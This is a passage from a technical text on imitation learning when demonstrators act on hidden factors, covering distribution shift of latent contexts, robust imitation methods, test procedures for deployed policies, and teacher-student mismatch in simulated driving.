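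Once the bound is as tight as the assumptions allow, its remaining width measures how much the conclusion depends on something nobody recorded. A single estimate hides this dependence. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, advises waiting for more data before deploying a policy that the existing data support poorly. The same advice applies when confounding makes the interval wide, except that the new data must be of a different kind.

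The calculation also helps to identify which data to collect. All the uncertainty about "always A" comes from the 30% of cases in which the demonstrator chose B. If it is safe, an experimenter can ask demonstrators to state their choice before acting, then try A in a random sample of the cases where they would have chosen B. If A succeeds in more than 60% of those cases, always choosing A beats the demonstrator, whatever the hidden variable.

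## When the hidden factor changes after training

The bounds in the previous section, and most of the guarantees before them, apply to the population that produced the recorded data. Engineers often deploy a policy in a different setting, such as another hospital or the same roads in winter. If a hidden factor is more or less common in the new setting, a policy that matched the demonstrator can fail even though every recorded variable looks the same.

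### How a policy can match in one hospital and fail in another

Suppose two illnesses produce identical recorded measurements, but illness 1 needs treatment A and illness 2 needs treatment B. Clinicians examine patients for signs that the record omits, and they choose the right treatment 90% of the time, whichever illness the patient has. In the training hospital, 90% of patients have illness 1, so clinicians give A to 82% of patients. A clone that always picks the clinicians' more common treatment gives A to everyone and is right 90% of the time, as often as the clinicians. In a second hospital, only 20% of patients have illness 1. The clinicians there are still right 90% of the time, but the clone is right only 20%.

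With u for the hidden factor and e for the population, the demonstrator's recorded behaviour is

P_e(a | s) = Σ_u π_E(a | s, u) · P_e(u | s)

The demonstrator's rule, π_E, is the same in both hospitals. A clone learns only the average on the left, which depends on how common each illness was in the training hospital. More records from that hospital would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

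The clinicians' decisions would reveal the problem, since clinicians in the second hospital give A to only 26% of patients. An engineer who monitored only the policy's inputs would miss it, because the measurements have the same distribution in both hospitals. Engineers should therefore collect some local decisions before the policy replaces the clinicians.

Some hidden factors can change without causing this failure. In Tagor and colleagues' two-route task, the wind did not influence the demonstrator, and a clone that ignored the compass matched the demonstrator however often the wind blew. The danger comes from factors that the demonstrator acted on or that distort one of the learner's inputs, as the wind distorted the compass.

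### A context that only the record omits

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies a seemingly easier case, in which the learner can see the hidden factor once deployed. Each episode has a context x, such as a patient's disability, which may affect both the reward and what happens next. The demonstrator saw the context and acted optimally, but the records omit it, perhaps for privacy or because engineers added the relevant sensor later. The learner can also practise in its own environment, but without rewards. It has to work out which action suits each context from these incomplete records.

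Let ρ_e(x) be the frequency of each context in the record and ρ_o(x) its frequency in use. The record shows how often the demonstrator took each action in each state, averaged over contexts. A natural approach is to look for a policy that produces the same frequencies in the learner's environment. The ambiguity set contains every deterministic policy π that does so:

Σ_x ρ_o(x) · d_π(s, a | x) = Σ_x ρ_e(x) · d_E(s, a | x) for every s and a

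Here d_π and d_E are the occupancy measures of the learner and the demonstrator in a given context.

The set can contain bad policies even when the two populations are identical. Every policy in it is the best one under some reward, such as a reward of 1 for each action the policy would choose. The record contains no rewards, so it cannot rule the policy out. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest picking a policy from the set at random for each episode, which at least avoids relying entirely on the worst one.

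### Opposite rules that leave the same record

When the populations may differ, the ambiguity can become complete. Imagine a robot that helps people with one weak arm to dress, and that makes a single decision, which sleeve to put on first. In the demonstrations, the left sleeve went first 80% of the time. Two explanations fit:

| Demonstrator's rule | Patients in the record with a weak left arm | Left sleeve first |
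|---|---|---|
| Start with the weak arm | 80% | 80% |
| Start with the strong arm | 20% | 80% |

Suppose one reward function gives 1 for starting with the weak arm and 0 otherwise, and another gives 1 for starting with the strong arm and 0 otherwise. Always starting with the weak arm earns 1 on every patient under the first function and 0 under the second, and always starting with the strong arm does the reverse. The record omits both the reward and which arm is weak, so the two rules produce identical data at any sample size. A learner that picks the wrong rule gets the worst possible score in any patient population. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this catastrophic imitation.

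Such a pair of rules provably exists whenever the context doesn't affect how states change and there are at least as many contexts as actions. The first rule assigns a different context to each action, and the second shifts every assignment by one. Suitable context frequencies then make the two records identical. The theorem places no limit on how much the frequencies can change, and it doesn't imply that every record is this ambiguous.

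Matching the record can lead the learner to the wrong rule. Suppose the demonstrator always dressed the weak arm first, and 80% of the recorded patients had a weak left arm, but only 20% of the robot's patients do. If the robot follows the demonstrator's rule, it will put the left sleeve on first 20% of the time, instead of the 80% in the record. It can match the record exactly by following the opposite rule. A method that matches frequencies will therefore reach zero training error by choosing the wrong sleeve first for every patient.

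Tennenholtz and colleagues found this pattern in a simulated recommender system. The imitator learned to choose slates of 10 documents for users with 20 features, from 100 demonstrations that omitted those features. In the demonstrations, the typical feature value rose steadily from about 0.27 for the first feature to 0.71 for the last. When the user population was the same in training and use, the imitator reached the optimal score. Its score fell as the population changed, and when the order of the features was fully reversed, it learned a catastrophic policy that looked optimal by its own measure. Tennenholtz and colleagues acknowledge that these user populations may not be realistic.

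A limit on how much the frequencies can have changed sometimes resolves the ambiguity. Here, Γ is the largest factor by which the odds of a context can differ between the recorded demonstrations and deployment. (In the previous section, Γ limited a hidden variable's influence on the demonstrator's choices.) If 80% of the robot's patients have a weak left arm, the strong-arm explanation requires that only 20% of the recorded patients had one, a 16-fold change in the odds. An analyst who can defend a Γ below 16 can reject that explanation. If the robot's patients are evenly split, both explanations require a fourfold change, so no value of Γ can rule out one without the other.

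The general version of this idea is much weaker. It enlarges the ambiguity set to include every policy whose frequencies differ from the recorded ones by less than Γ − 1. Since frequencies lie between 0 and 1, the set excludes almost nothing once Γ reaches 2. Recording the context in a few new demonstrations is far more effective. In the dressing example, one demonstration on a patient whose weak arm is known would distinguish the two rules.

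### When the reward does not depend on the context

Imitation is safer if the context affects how states change but not the reward. Two policies that take each action in each state equally often then earn the same average reward, whatever the contexts were. Every policy in the ambiguity set therefore earns the same average reward as the demonstrator did in the recorded data.

Tennenholtz and colleagues go further and state that every such policy is optimal, provided that every context in use also occurs in the record. But this holds only if the best achievable average reward is the same in both populations. Suppose 80% of recorded patients are hard to dress and 20% are easy, and success earns 1 for every patient. Action A succeeds with 50% of hard patients and 65% of easy ones, while action B succeeds with 40% and 100%. The demonstrator uses A for hard patients and B for easy ones, and succeeds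 60% of the time. If 80% of the robot's patients are easy, using B for hard patients and A for easy ones reproduces both the 80% share of A and the 60% success rate, but the demonstrator's rule would succeed with 90% of these patients.

The experiment supporting the theorem probably avoids this difficulty. An agent had to reach a goal and avoid a mine on a 15 × 15 grid divided into four rooms, and the demonstrations omitted the layout of the walls. Changing how often each layout occurred made little difference to the trained agent, which could see the walls when it acted. The agent can presumably reach the goal in any layout, so the best achievable reward should be about the same in both populations.

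A context that affects how states change also affects the recorded trajectories. If the learner's own trajectories reveal the context reliably, and how often each context occurs changes only to a limited extent, an analyst can use the same evidence to infer the context of old demonstrations. The hardest case is therefore a context that changes which action is right but has no visible effect on what happens next.

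### Correcting the record once rewards are available

A learner that receives rewards while practising can learn the right rule even if its demonstration record has the wrong mix of contexts. The demonstrations then speed up its exploration by guiding it. But if the learner also tries to match the unadjusted record, it may learn a worse policy, as the dressing robot would.

Corrective trajectory sampling, the method that Tennenholtz and colleagues propose, adjusts the mix. Each demonstration comes from a single context, so giving some demonstrations more weight than others changes the context frequencies without anyone having to know the contexts. With w_i for the weight on demonstration i and d_i for its state-action frequencies, the learner solves

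max_π ( E_π[reward] − λ · min_w D( d_π , Σ_i w_i · d_i ) )

where D measures the difference between two distributions and λ sets how strongly the demonstrations guide the learner. Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Try many sets of weights on whole demonstrations, and keep the set that brings them closest to the learner's behaviour.
3. Train a network to score how closely a state and action resemble the reweighted demonstrations.
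4. Update the policy using the true reward plus a bonus based on that score.

In the dressing example, reweighting the demonstrations so that the left-first share falls from 80% to 20% makes the record consistent with the correct rule. But the original weights fit the opposite rule equally well, so reweighting alone cannot show which rule is correct. The method needs the reward to settle this, so it does not solve the problem of pure imitation.

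Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that a version of the method converges to within ε of the best solution using on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, so halving the error can take 16 times as many samples. They don't prove that the demonstrations speed up learning, but they tested this with simulated robots that fed, dressed and bathed patients and gave them drinks. The hidden context included the patient's size, impairment and preferences. In the demonstrations, a share β of the patients came from altered populations and the rest from the usual one. In one altered population, 70% of patients had a tremor instead of the usual 20%, and 80% were men instead of 30%.

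The experiments compared β = 0.3 with β = 0.8, averaging five runs for each. Larger shifts strongly affected success at feeding, drinking and dressing, where the patient's body determines where the spoon, cup or sleeve has to go. The dressing robot did not learn to do its task well when training ignored the shift, and correcting for the shift could improve results considerably. In all four tasks, though, learning with demonstrations, whether or not the shift was corrected for, worked better than learning from the reward alone. Much of what the demonstrations showed, such as how to bring a cup towards a face, was probably useful for every patient.

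### Why robustness to shifts in recorded states is not enough

Distributionally robust imitation trains a policy for the worst case over a range of possible conditions, which sounds like the right protection. Most such methods, however, allow for changes in how often the learner meets each recorded state. In Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, the basic objective is

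min_π max_{d ∈ 𝒬} E_{s∼d}[ ℓ(π(s), π_E(s)) ]

where ℓ is the imitation loss and 𝒬 is a set of possible state distributions. This helps when, for example, a camera in one room records more often than a camera in another, so that the first room is overrepresented. Seo and colleagues' algorithm, DrilDICE, considers only distributions that some policy could actually produce, and penalises those far from the record. But Seo and colleagues explicitly assume that the demonstrator's action in a given recorded state is the same in training and in use. A change in a hidden factor breaks that assumption.

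Related methods address other changes but also assume that the demonstrator acts on the recorded state alone. *Balance Equation-based Distributionally Robust Offline Imitation Learning* (Agrawal, Jain and colleagues, 2025) allows for altered physics, such as a heavier robot or a weaker motor. It takes the worst case over the states that the demonstrator would then visit, but keeps the demonstrator's response to each state fixed. *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues, 2025) combines imitation training that limits the effects of the policy's own errors with a low-level controller that counteracts disturbances and modelling errors. This combination gives a certified limit on how far the resulting behaviour may stray. *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) adds safety constraints and tests the approach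 on a drone that must avoid unsafe regions.

Tagor and colleagues prove that reweighting states cannot remove confounding bias when there is a single decision and every possible observation appears in the record. For each observation, the action with the lowest expected loss is the one the demonstrator took most often. A policy that always chooses this action minimises the loss under every weighting of the observations, so it also minimises the worst-case loss. In the training hospital, choosing treatment A differs from the clinicians' choice 18% of the time and choosing B differs 82% of the time, whatever the patient's measurements. So no reweighting of patients by their measurements would lead the learner to choose B.

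In the two-route example, robust methods of this kind therefore return the same compass-following clone as ordinary cloning, and its success drops just as much when the wind changes. One of the two compass readings fell from 58% to 42% of cases, but preparing for that shift would not have helped, because the relationship between each reading and the wind also changed.

Reweighting can still improve a policy over many decisions by reducing compounding error. Tagor and colleagues suggest combining it with a causal choice of inputs, since reweighting determines where to measure the loss but not which variables the policy may use.

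### Moving policies between populations

An analyst with data from several populations can sometimes calculate what would work in a new one. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) notes that the best action in each case stays the same if only the mix of recorded cases changes, but may change if the expected reward of an action in a given case changes. A shift in a hidden factor can change that expected reward, because it is an average over the factor.

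Suppose a laboratory test is positive or negative, and treatment cannot affect the result. In hospital 1, treatment A cures 90% of patients with a positive test and 30% of those with a negative one, while treatment B cures 50% and 70%, respectively. A second dataset shows how common positive tests are in the hospital where the policy will be used.

| Population | Positive tests | Cured by A | Cured by B |
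|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 80% | 78% | 54% |
| New hospital | 20% | 42% | 66% |

The best treatment for a patient whose test result is unknown changes from A to B. With w for the test result, x for what the deployed policy can see and subscripts for the two datasets, the calculation is

E_new[Y | x, a] = Σ_w E₁[Y | x, a, w] · P₂(w | x)

Neither dataset could provide the answer alone, and the policy doesn't need the test result in use. But the formula is correct only if no other hidden variable influenced both treatment and recovery in hospital 1. When one did, Liao and colleagues replace the simple averages with estimates based on instruments, proxies and negative controls, which are variables that reveal hidden influences because they have no direct causal link to the action or the outcome. Their method needs several assumptions:

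- The analyst knows which causal mechanisms may differ between populations.
- Every mechanism that matters in the new population is the same in at least one of the datasets.
- The instruments and proxies are valid and vary enough to determine a unique answer.
- The data cover the situations and actions that a good policy would encounter.
- The data include rewards.

Because data are limited, the algorithm chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across the models that the data support. For single decisions with simple linear models, the gap to the best policy shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The version for sequences of decisions also assumes normally distributed noise in how states change.

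Most demonstration records lack rewards, so this method can't be used with them. Bo and Ghassami's proxy method does not need rewards, but it protects only against changes in the unreliable sensor's errors. Once deployed, the policy doesn't read that sensor, so those changes don't affect it. However, the policy is based on an average over the hidden factor, so a change in that factor's frequency does alter the answer.

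In the earlier example of slippery roads, P(brake) = (5/3) · P(sensor fires) − 0.5, and the policy did not brake because the sensor fired in only 45% of records. If the sensor fires in 66% of records in a new region, drivers would brake 60% of the time, and the policy should brake. An analyst could make this update without new demonstrations, but only if the sensor's error rates are the same in both regions. Otherwise, more frequent firing could mean slipperier roads or a worse sensor.

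The update also requires drivers in both regions to respond to the same conditions in the same way, as Bo and Ghassami assume. Human demonstrators may not do so, because they learn what is common locally. Clinicians who see illness 2 every day will probably suspect it sooner than those who rarely see it, so a change in the hidden factor's frequency can also change the demonstrator's rule.

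## Designing tests that expose reliance on hidden inputs

A change in a hidden factor can make a policy fail without altering any of its inputs, so engineers need to test for this weakness before deployment. The usual test, which compares the policy's predictions with held-out demonstrations, can't reveal a missing input because the same hidden variable influenced the demonstrator in those demonstrations too.

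In the tail-light example, no policy that reads only Z can score better than the clone on held-out footage. A misleading input, such as the compass in the maze, can even improve the score, because it helps predict the demonstrator's actions in held-out runs as well as training runs.

### Failures that held-out demonstrations cannot contain

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to pick up a ball with a low-cost robot arm and compared their errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 real attempts. The policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrator always moved, so no held-out demonstration contained this failure. Cutting the idle period at the start of the training demonstrations raised success from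 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, an improvement that the held-out scores did not predict.

The ranking is partly an artefact, because Cowling scored the policies over different numbers of future steps. Two other policies, scored over the same 50 steps, had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11), but one succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other in 73%. When only attempts in which the arm started moving are counted, the success rates were 71% and 73%. The experiment covers one task on one arm, and the failure to start moving resembles the inertia problem more than a hidden input. It still shows why engineers should report each type of failure separately, as Cowling recommends. Driving has a similar problem. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found no significant correlation between prediction error and closed-loop scores.

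### A test procedure

The following steps start with the simplest closed-loop test and add the interventions that it lacks.

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Let the policy act | Compounding errors, failure to start, inputs whose absence often matters | Reliance on a signal that stays accurate during the test |
| 2. Set the hidden variable in a simulator | Failures that this variable causes | Variables that the simulator lacks |
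| 3. Report results for each value | Severe failures in rare conditions | Failures that need a rare combination of conditions |
| 4. Disturb accompanying signals | Reliance on those signals | Signals that nobody disturbed |
| 5. Force an early mistake | Latching and poor recovery | Mistakes of other kinds |
| 6. Sweep the hidden factor's frequency | Populations in which the average becomes unacceptable | Changes in the factor's effects |
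| 7. Compare with randomised data | Confounding by variables that nobody listed | Long sequences and actions too dangerous to randomise |

The first step is not enough by itself, because in Tagor and colleagues' mazes a closed-loop test under the training conditions would sometimes have favoured the policies that used the misleading sensor. Real logs are still useful alongside a simulator because they contain hidden influences that nobody modelled. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends at least one test based on real logs and one in which other road users react to the car.

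### Setting the hidden variable

In a simulator, an engineer can run the same scene repeatedly with the same starting positions and random events, changing only the hidden variable, such as ice. Waiting for ice to occur by itself makes its effect harder to isolate, because it often comes with darkness and light traffic, which also affect driving. The demonstrator should face the same scenes, with access to the usual information.

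The tail-light example shows why the comparison with the demonstrator is necessary. The test holds the recorded positions and speeds at Z = 0 and switches the light L between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Reward when L = 0 | Reward when L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 1 | 1 |
| Always accelerate | 1 | 0 |
| Clone that chooses at random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Comparing the two columns exposes the policy that always accelerates, but the clone looks equally competent in both. Only a comparison with the driver's results reveals its problem. If the driver fails on ice as often as the policy does, a missing input is a less likely explanation, because ice may be difficult for everyone.

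### Failure rates and sample sizes

Suppose a hidden factor is present in 2% of episodes and the policy fails in 30% of those, compared with 0.1% of the rest. If q is the share of episodes with the factor, the average failure rate is

F(q) = 0.30q + 0.001(1 − q)

At q = 0.02, the average is about 0.7%, which would satisfy a 1% limit. With the same policy, the average exceeds that limit once the factor is present in about 3% of episodes, and it reaches 6.1% at 20%.

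To show that a policy fails in fewer than 1% of episodes with the factor, an engineer can run n independent episodes with the factor and require that none fail. A policy that fails each episode with probability p passes this test with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.01, this drops below 5% at n = 299, so about 300 failure-free episodes are enough for 95% confidence. If the factor occurs in 2% of episodes and the engineer draws episodes at random, it takes about 15,000 on average to include 300 with the factor, and about 16,400 to be 95% sure of including that many. Setting the factor in a simulator avoids running the episodes without it.

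Finding a severe problem takes far fewer episodes than ruling one out. Ten episodes with the factor present would produce at least one failure 97% of the time. But 300 episodes drawn at random would include only about six with the factor, and six such episodes would produce no failures 12% of the time.

The calculation is valid only if the engineer fixes the number of episodes in advance, because continuing until a long enough run of successes appears would make the test too easy to pass. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 episodes. The episodes must also vary as they would in real use, because 300 near-identical runs on the same stretch of road provide much less evidence than 300 independent ones.

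### Disturbing signals that accompany the task

The fourth step is to break associations that hold in the demonstrations but may not hold in use. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on two tasks, each with its own written instruction and camera position, so a policy could identify the task from either. They then swapped the camera positions and counted how often the gripper first closed near the bowl that matched the camera position instead of the instruction. The SmolVLA model never took this shortcut, but some other models trained on the same data did. Engineers therefore need to repeat the test when they change the underlying model, even if the demonstrations stay the same.

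Running every combination on a robot is slow, so Gerigk and colleagues also developed a measure that needs no robot runs. It compares the network's internal activity in a swapped case with its activity in the two original tasks. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, it had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the rate of shortcuts. The measure could help an engineer decide which models to test most thoroughly.

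Inspecting failed attempts is less reliable than changing one signal at a time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that had to pull a book from a shelf vertically if another book lay on top of it and horizontally otherwise. In the demonstrations, a white background accompanied the horizontal pulls. When tested with a white background, the robot succeeded 44% of the time, often pulling horizontally and making the upper book fall. A classifier trained to recognise failed attempts appeared to attribute the failures to the upper book. Another method traced them to demonstrations of horizontal pulls against a white background, and rebalancing the training data raised success to 84%.

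*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests driving planners by removing each detected object from the input and measuring how much the planned path changes. It compares this change with an estimate of whether the object could physically affect the car, based on the object's position, movement and type. The estimate uses physics because statistics from the training data cannot distinguish a cause from a false association that holds throughout the data. The experiments also show that if a test deletes exactly the objects that a proposed repair already ignores, the repaired planner gets a perfect score whether or not the repair was right. Inserting new irrelevant objects avoids this problem.

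A policy should sometimes respond to an object that is physically irrelevant. A parked gritting lorry, for example, can suggest ice even if it is nowhere near the car's path. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) judge relevance differently, by asking people to label the road users that influence human drivers. By either standard, a reaction to an irrelevant object is a reason to investigate, but the engineer still has to determine whether the association will hold in use.

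### Forcing an early mistake

An engineer can test a policy with memory by controlling the first few steps as if the hidden context were different, then handing over to the policy. For example, a car might enter an icy road at the speed a driver would choose on a dry one. The engineer then measures whether the policy corrects the speed and how long it takes. Having a demonstrator take over at the same point shows whether recovery was possible.

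In the five-armed bandit, a tester could force three unrewarded pulls of a wrong arm. In 30 such tests, a policy that treats those pulls as evidence would choose the same arm next about 13 times, compared with 3 for a policy that does not.

The tester should repeat this with different amounts of noise in the feedback. Swamy and colleagues found a sharp boundary between recovering and latching, so passing at one noise level is weak evidence that the policy will pass at another.

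### Sweeping the frequency

If the factor stays fixed during each episode and the policy no longer learns, F(q) gives the average failure rate for any population without new runs. If the factor can change during an episode, new runs are needed because an error made in one condition may carry over into the next.

A sweep can also test a training method if the engineer trains a new policy at each setting. Tennenholtz and colleagues did this in their recommender system, using a number β to move the user population gradually from the recorded one (β = 0) to its mirror image (β = 1). They plotted the true score next to the learner's own measure of success. An engineer without recorded rewards would see only the learner's measure, which did not show that the policy at β = 1 was catastrophic.

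### Comparing with randomised data

When chance selected the recorded actions with known probabilities p(a | s), an analyst can estimate a policy's value without knowing the hidden variables:

V(π) = (1/n) Σ_i r_i · π(a_i | s_i) / p(a_i | s_i)

Each reward r_i gets more weight if the policy is more likely to choose the recorded action than random assignment was. If the weighted estimate clearly differs from the one the ordinary record gives for the same population, as in the example of the physician who chose treatments by age, the difference reveals confounding even if nobody has identified the hidden variable.

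The method works best for short tasks. With ten decisions, each between two equally likely actions, only one random sequence in 1,024 matches a given fixed plan, so nearly all the data are useless for evaluating that plan. The results also apply only to the population in the trial.

### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the policy receives live data and makes predictions while a human remains in control. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) describes a version for cars, in which a virtual vehicle receives real sensor data but is not connected to the real car's controls. This exposes the policy to real conditions without adding risk on the road.

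However, the policy's actions do not affect later sensor readings. If the policy would have braked but the human did not, the next reading still comes from the car that kept going. Wang transforms the coordinates to allow for small differences between the virtual and real cars and limits how long each virtual car runs, but changing coordinates cannot show how other drivers would have responded to the braking.

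Shadow operation is especially poor at detecting latching. The policy's history contains the human's past actions instead of its own, so its inferences are sound during the test but may stop being sound as soon as it takes control.

Shadow operation can reveal a change in the demonstrator's behaviour at a new site. In the earlier example of two hospitals, the clone would disagree with clinicians in 18% of cases at the first hospital and 74% at the second. A jump this large should stop the release until someone explains it, although disagreement alone doesn't show who is right.

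In medicine, this kind of test is called a silent trial. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends it for checking accuracy, delays and technical reliability on incoming cases, but warns that it can't directly show whether a system reduces workload. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for conducting such trials. According to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, a project called CANAIRI is preparing guidelines. Until they exist, readers can learn little from a claim that a system passed a silent trial unless the developer also describes the trial.

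### Staged release and monitoring

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* proposes six stages: tests on past data, tests on data from other places and periods, a silent trial, a small study with clinicians, a randomised trial and continued monitoring. The same order suits other policies because each stage allows the policy's decisions to have more consequences.

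A limited release should randomise which episodes the policy controls. If supervisors switch it on only when conditions look easy, their judgement becomes a new hidden confounder and the policy will look safer than it is. Where randomising would be too dangerous, supervisors should at least record why they switched it on or off.

*Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* recommends tracking, after release, changes in equipment and population, subgroup results, failures and model versions. Tracking recorded inputs can't reveal every change in a hidden factor, so engineers should also measure the factor directly in a sample of episodes, for example by testing road friction. Leaving a small random share of episodes to humans would preserve the comparison that shadow operation provided.

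Counting failures can reveal a change, but only after harm has occurred. In the worked example, an alarm set at three failures in 100 episodes would sound about 3% of the time if the factor's frequency stayed at 2%, and about 95% of the time if it rose to 20%. At 20%, the policy would fail about six times on average in those 100 episodes. That may be tolerable for a robot that drops a ball, but not for a car. It is also unclear how well organisations respond to such alarms. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how they monitor, adapt and retire clinical models in practice.

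### Handing back control

When the relevant variable is hidden, a policy's own confidence is a poor trigger for handing control to a human. The clone in the two-hospital example would be just as confident in the second hospital as in the first. The trigger needs to be based on outside information, such as a weather warning or a report from someone who can see what the sensors miss.

The handover also needs testing. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) checks whether an automated car keeps operating until the driver takes over, whether the driver can then control the situation, and whether the car switches to reduced functionality if the driver doesn't respond. In *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (2021), every simulated crash happened in manual mode with a distracted driver. The paper attributes the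 crashes to human error, but a test that ended when the driver took control would have missed all of them, so testers should keep the test running until the vehicle is safe.

### What a simulator leaves out

A simulator tests only the variables that its designers included. If nobody modelled indicator lights, a policy that can't see them may pass every simulated test. Including a variable is not enough if the simulator models its effects wrongly. For example, simulated ice might lengthen braking distances without making the surrounding drivers slow down.

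One check is to repeat simulated tests on a closed track, as Reisgys, Plaum and colleagues describe in *Validation and Plausibilization of X-in-the-Loop Tests for Driving Automation*. Matching results support the simulator's physics, but a track also lacks much of what drivers respond to on public roads. Experienced demonstrators can help find what is missing from the simulator. If they perform worse in it than in reality, or ask for information it doesn't provide, engineers can investigate those specific differences.

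Real failures provide a stronger check of the simulator. The engineer should recreate each one in the simulator and record whether the policy fails there too. The overall failure rates should also match. If the simulator predicts a rate of 0.7%, a supervised real-world trial of 1,000 episodes should produce about seven failures. Twenty-five would be very unlikely by chance and would suggest that the simulator omits a variable or gets a variable's frequency or effect wrong.

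None of these checks proves that the list of variables is complete. Randomised data can reveal the influence of an unlisted variable. If rewards are available, the engineer can also report the value of Γ at which the policy's guarantee would fail.

### What a test report should state

A reader needs enough detail to judge whether the results apply to a different road, hospital or plant. A test report should therefore state:

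- the policy's version, intended use and intended population, and who is responsible for taking over
- every hidden variable considered, which ones the testers set, and why they left out the rest
- for each value of each variable, the number of independent episodes, the number and types of failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, and the demonstrator's results in the same conditions
- the expected frequency of each value in use, the evidence for it, and the frequency at which the average failure rate would become unacceptable
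- which accompanying signals the testers disturbed, how they chose them, and how often the policy followed the wrong signal
- which early mistakes they forced, and how often and how quickly the policy recovered
- how simulated results compared with real ones, including any real failures that the simulator could not reproduce
- whether a human or the policy was in control during each test
- the conditions that trigger a handover or withdrawal, and the results of testing them

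## Training and testing driving policies

A car's sensors rarely record the same information that a driver has. The table lists five things that may be available to a demonstrator but not to a learner. The demonstrator can be a person or a simulated teacher, a program that drives using the simulator's exact data.

| Information | Who may have it | How long it matters | What an engineer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
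| Road users hidden behind other objects | Simulated teacher, or a person with a better viewpoint | Seconds | Withhold it from the teacher, or add a sensor |
| Exact speeds and accelerations | Simulated teacher | Seconds | Make the teacher leave wider margins |
| The intended route | Both | The whole journey | Record it and give it to the learner |
| Eye contact with a pedestrian | Person | A moment | Use a sharper camera, or bound the loss |
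| A weather forecast | Person | Hours | Record it and give it to the learner |

The route and the forecast are the easiest missing inputs to supply, because a car can receive both before it sets off. Eye contact is harder to supply, because it is as brief as the tail-light signal in the earlier example and drivers may not remember relying on it.

### A teacher that sees too much

Researchers often train driving policies in CARLA, a traffic simulator, with a method called learning by cheating. A program that can read the simulator's exact state drives first, and a student policy then learns to reproduce its actions from cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The program can produce any number of demonstrations, but it acts on information the student never has. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this mismatch harms the student's driving and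 divided the mismatch into three asymmetries.

Visibility asymmetry arises when the teacher reacts to something the student cannot see. If the teacher brakes for a pedestrian behind a parked van, the student's data show a car braking on an apparently empty road. Nguyen and colleagues modified a rule-based teacher, PDM-Lite, to ignore moving road users that would not be visible in the student's cameras, given their size, the weather and the time of day. The new teacher, called LEAD, stops only for traffic lights within the camera's view. The student does not receive the speed limit as an input and sees signs only intermittently, so the teacher drives at the lower of the posted limit and the typical speed of nearby vehicles.

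Uncertainty asymmetry arises because the teacher has perfect measurements and the student has to estimate. Suppose an oncoming car is 70 metres away and travelling at 14 metres per second. The teacher measures a gap of exactly five seconds in which to turn across the car's path, and can safely use 4.8 of them. A student that underestimates the car's speed by about a tenth could estimate the same five-second gap when the car is only 4.5 seconds away, which is too close for a 4.8-second turn. The new teacher therefore brakes near visible hazards even when it has not predicted a collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and, when turning across traffic, treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are.

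In intent asymmetry, the teacher follows a detailed route, while the student receives a single target point somewhere ahead, which doesn't show whether the student should change lanes first. Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this by changing the student instead of the teacher.

### What the controlled comparison shows

To isolate the effect of the teacher, Nguyen and colleagues trained the same student design, TFv5, on datasets of equal size from the old and new teachers. They trained three students on each dataset and tested them on two benchmarks. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction.

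| Teacher | Student on Longest6 v2 | Student on Bench2Drive | Teacher on Longest6 v2 | Teacher on Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 22.5 | 83.6 | 73 | 97.0 |
| LEAD | 34.1 | 84.9 | 73 | 96.8 |

The student improved even though its teacher's driving score did not. In the graph used for the earlier test, making the teacher ignore a pedestrian that the student's sensors miss deletes the arrow from the pedestrian to the teacher's action. This removes a path that no variable in the student's record could block. This remedy changes the demonstrator to suit the sensors instead of recording or inferring the missing variable.

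The gain on Longest6 v2 is probably much larger because its routes are longer. A student that makes fewer mistakes per kilometre avoids more of them on a long route, and the penalties for mistakes multiply. Wang and colleagues list a penalty factor of 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, so one such collision on an otherwise perfect route reduces the score to 60, and three reduce it to about 22.

Nguyen and colleagues tested several changes to the teacher together, so the gain of 11.5 points may not come entirely from withholding information. Ignoring hidden road users removes information, but driving slowly in the rain and leaving wider gaps are changes of behaviour. An imprecise student would benefit from copying wider gaps even if it had all of the teacher's information. The new teacher was also better by one measure, completing 96.6% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, up from 92.3%.

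Even with the new teacher, the student remained 39 points behind it on Longest6 v2. Nguyen and colleagues then made further gains by changing the student itself, but these gains are not evidence about the teacher.

| Student, always with the LEAD teacher | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TFv5 | 34.1 | 84.9 |
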